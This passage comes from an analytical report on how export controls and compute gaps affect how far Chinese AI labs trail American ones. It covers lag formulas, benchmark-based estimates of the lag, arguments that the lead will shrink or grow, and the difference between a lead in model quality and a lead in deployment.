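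The cuts to chips and to reasoning traces come at about the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate. Suppose GLM-5.5 finally appears in March 2027 and disappoints. Z.ai might have had too few chips for pretraining, had too few reasoning traces for post-training, or made a mistake with a model four times the size of its last one. A good model would also be hard to interpret, because Z.ai could have used stockpiled chips, found another model to distill from, or done most of the training before the rule took effect.

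Losing access to distillation and losing rented chips should affect different stages of training, which offers one way to tell their effects apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the crackdown on distillation would hurt sooner, because it affects post-training for intermediate releases, while the loss of remote chips would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. A lab with too few chips should therefore produce smaller or later base models, whereas a lab with too little access to models it can distill from should produce a good base model that improves less than usual in post-training. Chinese labs often publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so outsiders could measure how much post-training improved it.

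The labs also differ in how much they depend on each source. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the loss of rented chips matters most, Moonshot should slow down more than DeepSeek. Alibaba is a less useful test because it was by far the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's counts and has a large chip stockpile of its own.

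Domestic chips complicate even this comparison. If DeepSeek V5 disappoints, the cause might be faults in new hardware and software that engineers will fix within a year, rather than a lack of compute. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

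## How long a compute advantage sustains a national lead

A follower that can use all the leader's ideas should eventually reach any level of performance the leader has reached, because better techniques and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of doing so. Meanwhile, the leader uses the same improvements to advance further. A compute advantage therefore delays the follower. The capability lag measures this delay as the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the follower matching it.

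### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how one improvement can spread a capability and also keep the leader ahead. In their model, money buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware prices, and that compute produces a level of performance that depends on the algorithms. Better hardware or algorithms have two effects:

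- The access effect makes a fixed level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect raises the level that every budget can reach, including the largest one.

Suppose a capability takes 100 units of compute to train, and the leader has 50 units and the follower 5. If efficiency improves fivefold, the capability takes 20 units and only the leader can reach it. After another fivefold improvement it takes 4 units, so the follower can reach it too. By then the leader's 50 units are equivalent to 1,250 units at the original efficiency, over twelve times what the capability first required.

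The model has several exceptions, including performance ceilings. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute no longer brings useful improvement. The leader stops improving while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise twenty commands doesn't become more useful when its model learns rare words.

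Secrecy helps the leader because only the leader gets the performance effect of a technique it keeps to itself. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

Released weights can narrow a national lead because they give the follower a finished model without the cost of training it. At present this mostly helps third parties, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights while the best American ones are closed. Stealing a closed model's weights would give the thief the same benefit.

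A small lead can also be worth a lot when competitors fight over a fixed prize. In financial trading, for example, a slightly better model can take most of the profit, so the absolute gap in performance is a poor guide to what the lead is worth.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader has r times the follower's compute. Efficiency improves by a factor of g a year for both, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of h a year. After t years, the follower's effective compute has grown by (g·h)^t. It matches the leader's present level when that growth equals r, so

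t = ln r / ln(g·h)

If r is 10, g is 3 and the follower's compute stays constant (h = 1), the lag is 2.1 years. If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year (h = 4), the lag is 11 months.

The formula assumes that both labs get every new idea at once, that each idea gives the same gain at every scale, and that the follower doesn't distil the leader's models. It also assumes that performance depends only on effective compute.

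The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so enlarging the gap adds little time. With g = 3 and h = 4, a 20-fold gap instead of a 10-fold one lengthens the lag from 11 months to 14, and even a 100-fold gap gives only 22. Stopping the growth of the follower's compute lengthens the lag from 11 months to 25. A government that wants to preserve a lead therefore gains more from slowing the follower's compute growth year after year than from a single cut to its compute.

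If a follower publishes its inventions, the leader can adopt them too, and the follower loses most of the time it would have gained. In the earlier example, keeping a technique with a gain of 3 secret would cut the lag from 11 months to 6, but the lag returns to 11 once the leader adopts it. The follower still reaches the leader's old level sooner, but the leader has moved past that level.

Relaxing the assumptions lengthens the lag by only a few months. If each new technique reaches the follower six months late, the lag rises by three months, from 11 to 14, because the follower's compute also keeps growing. A scale-dependent technique that widens the gap from 10-fold to 12.6-fold, as in the earlier example, adds about a month.

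A bigger complication is that published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which depends on how fast the leader has been growing. Suppose both labs have increased their compute fourfold a year, and then the follower's compute suddenly stops growing. The measured lag that day is still 11 months, although the follower now needs 25 months to reach the leader's present level. A year later, the measured lag will have risen to only 18 months. If the November 2026 rule on rented chips works, the first lags published after it will understate its effect.

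### How fast efficiency improves

The least certain number in the formula is g. The value of 3 is close to an older estimate of 2.8 by Anson Ho and colleagues, which *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses. Epoch AI later estimated about 6, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16 to 60. The table gives the lag for a tenfold compute gap at each value.

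| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Lag if the follower's compute is constant | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 5 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who know what they are aiming for can collect suitable data, copy a design that works and train on a better model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example of a model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with about 3 per cent of its training compute. These methods don't necessarily help anyone build a better model than the best existing one.

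The estimates also rest on little data. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, they require a model's training compute, its release date and its score on a test that stays useful for years, but the compute and the score are often missing. One method picks a performance level and draws a line through the few models that reached it with less and less compute, which occasionally implies an absurd improvement of 30,000 times a year.

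Statistical models use the data more fully but need stronger assumptions. One was built on the assumption that every lab has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, and all of them may include gains that come from practice on public benchmarks rather than from general improvement.

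Epoch AI's newsletter gives a rough best guess that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and its compute grows fourfold a year, that interval implies a lag of between 5 and 13 months.

The catch-up rate is more relevant for a follower, but it probably includes gains from distillation, which the formula leaves out. American labs are now trying to prevent distillation, so a value of g measured in 2025 may be too high for 2027.

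### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. To measure China's lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day and found when the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

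Open models are a separate category, although the best ones are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI used a more generous rule for them, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber tasks. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The table adds two results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

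| What was compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
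| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, checking furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

At least part of the difference between the 7-month lag for Chinese models and the 3-month lag for open models comes from how ties are handled. Early American open models, such as Meta's Llama series, may also have shortened the lag for open models.

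The measured lag depends on which earlier model it is counted from. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. That is above GPT-5, released in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was released that November and scored 153.5. The lag is over eight months counting from GPT-5's release and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro's.

Other evaluations measure the gap between models at a single point in time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well behind the American models on ExploitBench, which tests how far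 a model can get in exploiting 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. These findings are consistent with a lag of four to seven months, because American models improved a great deal at cyber tasks in that time.

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, the best Chinese model trailed the leader by 9 points in June 2026 and by 18 in late November. These gaps are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between and added some on which Chinese models do poorly. In June, Claude Fable 5 had 60 points and GLM-5.2 had 51, according to index data collected in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

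The June data also show that the same gap can look much worse in points than in months. GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the leader, yet it matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a journalist's estimate. The article presents Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with the best closed models as a general gap in intelligence, although the published result was for cyber tasks.

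Most of the known errors make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. The post also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly, and this would overstate the gap.

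Release dates also make Chinese labs look closer to American labs than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American lab holds a model back for three months, a seven-month gap between releases means a gap of about ten months between finished models.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

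The formula can also be used to estimate the compute gap from the lag. With g = 3 and h = 4, a lag of 7 months implies that the leader has 12^(7/12), or about 4.3, times as much compute as the follower. Estimates for individual training runs suggest a larger gap. Epoch AI's dataset lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate Epoch labels speculative, and Kimi K2.5, released about six months later with a slightly lower score, at 5.8 × 10^24. GPT-5 therefore took about 11 times as much compute by these figures, and xAI's Grok 4 may have taken far more than GPT-5.

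Faster efficiency gains would explain much of the discrepancy. A 7-month lag implies an 8.6-fold compute gap if g is 10, and an 11-fold gap if g is 16. Correcting the lag has a similar effect. If g is 3, a 10-month lag implies an 8-fold gap, and the 14-month lag suggested by the private benchmarks implies an 18-fold gap. A short measured lag is therefore compatible with a tenfold compute disadvantage and isn't strong evidence that compute matters little.

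Labs also differ in how efficiently they train. In the same dataset, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from three months earlier, scores 142.0. DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Anthropic about 3.3 × 10^25, over eight times as much. Three months of general progress can't account for that difference. DeepSeek may have had a more efficient design, Anthropic may have spent compute on abilities that the index hardly measures, and distillation could have contributed too. The FLOP figures are also estimates.

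Another possibility is that the gap between the biggest training runs is a poor guide to the gap between countries. Several competing companies split America's chips, and each repeats some of the others' experiments and serves its own customers. China also has several competing labs, so this explanation holds only if China's compute is less fragmented than America's, and no one has published figures that show whether it is.

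Rented and smuggled chips may also make the true r for the two countries smaller than outsiders assume. But they don't affect a comparison between two training runs whose FLOP are known.

### The case that the advantage shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues argue that even a rapidly growing compute advantage eventually becomes almost worthless. They compare a "meek" model, trained with a constant budget of $1,000, with a leader whose budget starts at the same $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and cheaper hardware (1.4-fold). They calculate loss with a scaling law based on Chinchilla:

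L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The rest of the loss shrinks as the effective compute, C, grows. The table shows the two models over time.

| Years | Leader's compute relative to the meek model | Removable loss, meek model | Removable loss, leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
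| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap in loss between the leader and the lower-compute "meek" model peaks after a little over three years. After that, the meek model has more loss left to remove, so the progress both models share narrows the gap faster than the leader's extra compute widens it. With the older, flatter Kaplan scaling law, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The gap still peaks and then narrows under many other growth rates, provided the shared progress continues.

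China's position is much better than the meek model's because its compute also grows. If the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, its removable loss stays at about 1.4 times the leader's. The absolute difference in loss shrinks towards zero, even though the lag in months stays constant.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors as the first paper, shows that whether the leader keeps a meaningful advantage depends on the measure. Two labs whose compute keeps growing exponentially must eventually converge on any smooth measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, they generally converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow function of compute C. They diverge on a measure that grows with log C, for example, because the logarithms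 of their compute move steadily apart.

The same ability can often be measured in both ways. Suppose the follower's model completes each step of a task correctly 99 per cent of the time and the leader's 99.9 per cent. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point, but on a task with 100 steps the follower's model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the leader's 90 per cent. The length of task a model can finish has no obvious upper limit, so the leader's advantage on this measure can last even as the difference per step disappears.

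In chess, by contrast, a cheap phone can already run an engine that beats any human, so a supercomputer offers no further advantage to someone who only needs to beat a grandmaster. More compute can still improve an engine, which matters when it plays another engine.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls only delay a rival when performance gains stop being useful past some point, but can sustain a lasting gap when they don't. The controls would probably only delay a rival from gaining some dangerous capabilities, since a model that can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen doesn't need to get better to be a threat. Even when a rival does catch up, it can take a long time, and the gap usually widens before it narrows.

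The evidence for convergence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that AI models in a fixed price range were closing in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so some convergence was inevitable. When they used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They are also unsure that their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system can learn things that no human text contains.

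### The case that the advantage grows

The formula uses the same g for both labs. The argument for a growing lead is that the leader's g will be higher, because more experiment compute lets it test more ideas and it can keep the best ones secret. If the leader's efficiency improves fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to about 24-fold after three years.

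Commercial success can add to a compute advantage. A company with the best model attracts customers, uses their payments to buy more chips, and may be able to tie them to its other products. Pilz and colleagues note that such advantages can outlast the performance lead that produced them. With less compute, Chinese labs could instead lose funding and engineers. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar told the Hindustan Times that stalling is "an existential risk" for labs without other profitable businesses, because they need new models to raise money. An investor in Shanghai warned that talented engineers might leave for countries with more chips.

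AI-assisted research could have the largest effect. If models do much of the work of inventing techniques, the size of a lab's research staff depends on how many copies of the models the lab can run, and the leader can run more. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI speeds up software progress, which produces better AI. The loop accelerates if a measure called the returns to software research is above 1. Estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

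If growth in effective compute sped up, a lag that stayed constant in months would become a wider gap in capability. A 7-month lead gives the leader 4.3 times the follower's effective compute if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and 56 times if it grows 1,000-fold a year. The leader could use that advantage while it lasted, even if the follower reached every level 7 months later.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, AIs doing research would need compute for experiments as well as for running copies of themselves, so progress might not accelerate much without more chips. That would slow the leader, although the shortage would be worse for the follower. Second, secrets leak through employees who change jobs, papers by other labs and products that competitors can study. If every secret technique reaches the follower within a year or two, the leader's software lead can't grow beyond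 a year or two of progress.

Chinese lab leaders have supported both views. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin spoke about Alibaba's shortage of research compute and put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Bloomberg reported that Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap between the countries might be widening. By June, Tang sounded more optimistic. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times.

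Tang's statements are compatible because Fable's capabilities are fixed, while the American frontier keeps advancing. Through the access effect, a Chinese lab could match Fable within months while the best American model moved further ahead. Lin's estimate concerns something harder still, overtaking the American frontier. He made it before the restrictions of late 2026, which have probably made overtaking harder.

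In the near term, the argument for a growing advantage looks somewhat stronger, mainly because the follower's compute growth is under pressure while American companies keep adding compute. Over decades, the argument from diminishing returns is harder to rebut for any task with a clear standard for what counts as good enough. Neither side has measured how much faster efficiency improves inside the leading labs than outside them, which would settle the dispute.

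### A lead in models and a lead in deployment

All the measured lags compare each side's best model and don't measure how many copies each country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the inference compute, it can answer ten times as many questions or run ten times as many AI agents. A technique that reduces the compute needed for inference leaves that ratio unchanged once both countries use it.

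A country that leads in AI could lose its lead in models overnight if the weights of its best model were published, but it would keep almost all of its lead in deployment. If an American lab published its best model tomorrow, Chinese companies would have the same model but still lack the chips to serve it widely. American companies can also download Chinese models and run them on their own larger stock of chips.

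The access effect does apply to deployment at a fixed quality. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, although competition between sellers causes some of that fall. At that rate, a country that spends a tenth as much as the leader on inference could, in about a year, run as much of today's best AI as the leader runs now. The leader could then run nine times as much of it as it does today, or spend the money on better models.

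The size of the deployment gap depends on whether processing speed or memory bandwidth limits the chips. Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 25 times as many as the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, according to Tom's Hardware. But Rubin's memory bandwidth is only about 5 times as high, at 19.2 to 22 terabytes a second against 4 for the Huawei chip. Since memory bandwidth often limits inference speed, Huawei's chip should compare better there than in training, but the company's low chip production matters more for the national total.

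Whether a lead in model quality or in the number of copies matters more depends on the use. An intelligence agency searching for flaws in a rival's software may need the best model but only a few thousand copies of it, which even a country short of chips can run. Making an entire economy more productive takes vast numbers of copies, but a model several months old may be good enough. Having more copies can also help a defender whose model is only as good as the attacker's. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader near a performance ceiling could still protect itself by running more or faster copies than an attacker.

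A follower can also get better answers to fewer problems by letting a weaker model work longer on each one. Gundlach and colleagues use a simple rule that halving the training compute and doubling the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. By that rule, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's model on a hard problem by using ten times the inference compute. But if the follower also has only a tenth of the leader's inference chips, it could solve only a hundredth as many such problems as the leader. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because longer reasoning eventually stops helping, and the weaker model would then be unable to solve some problems however long it worked on them.
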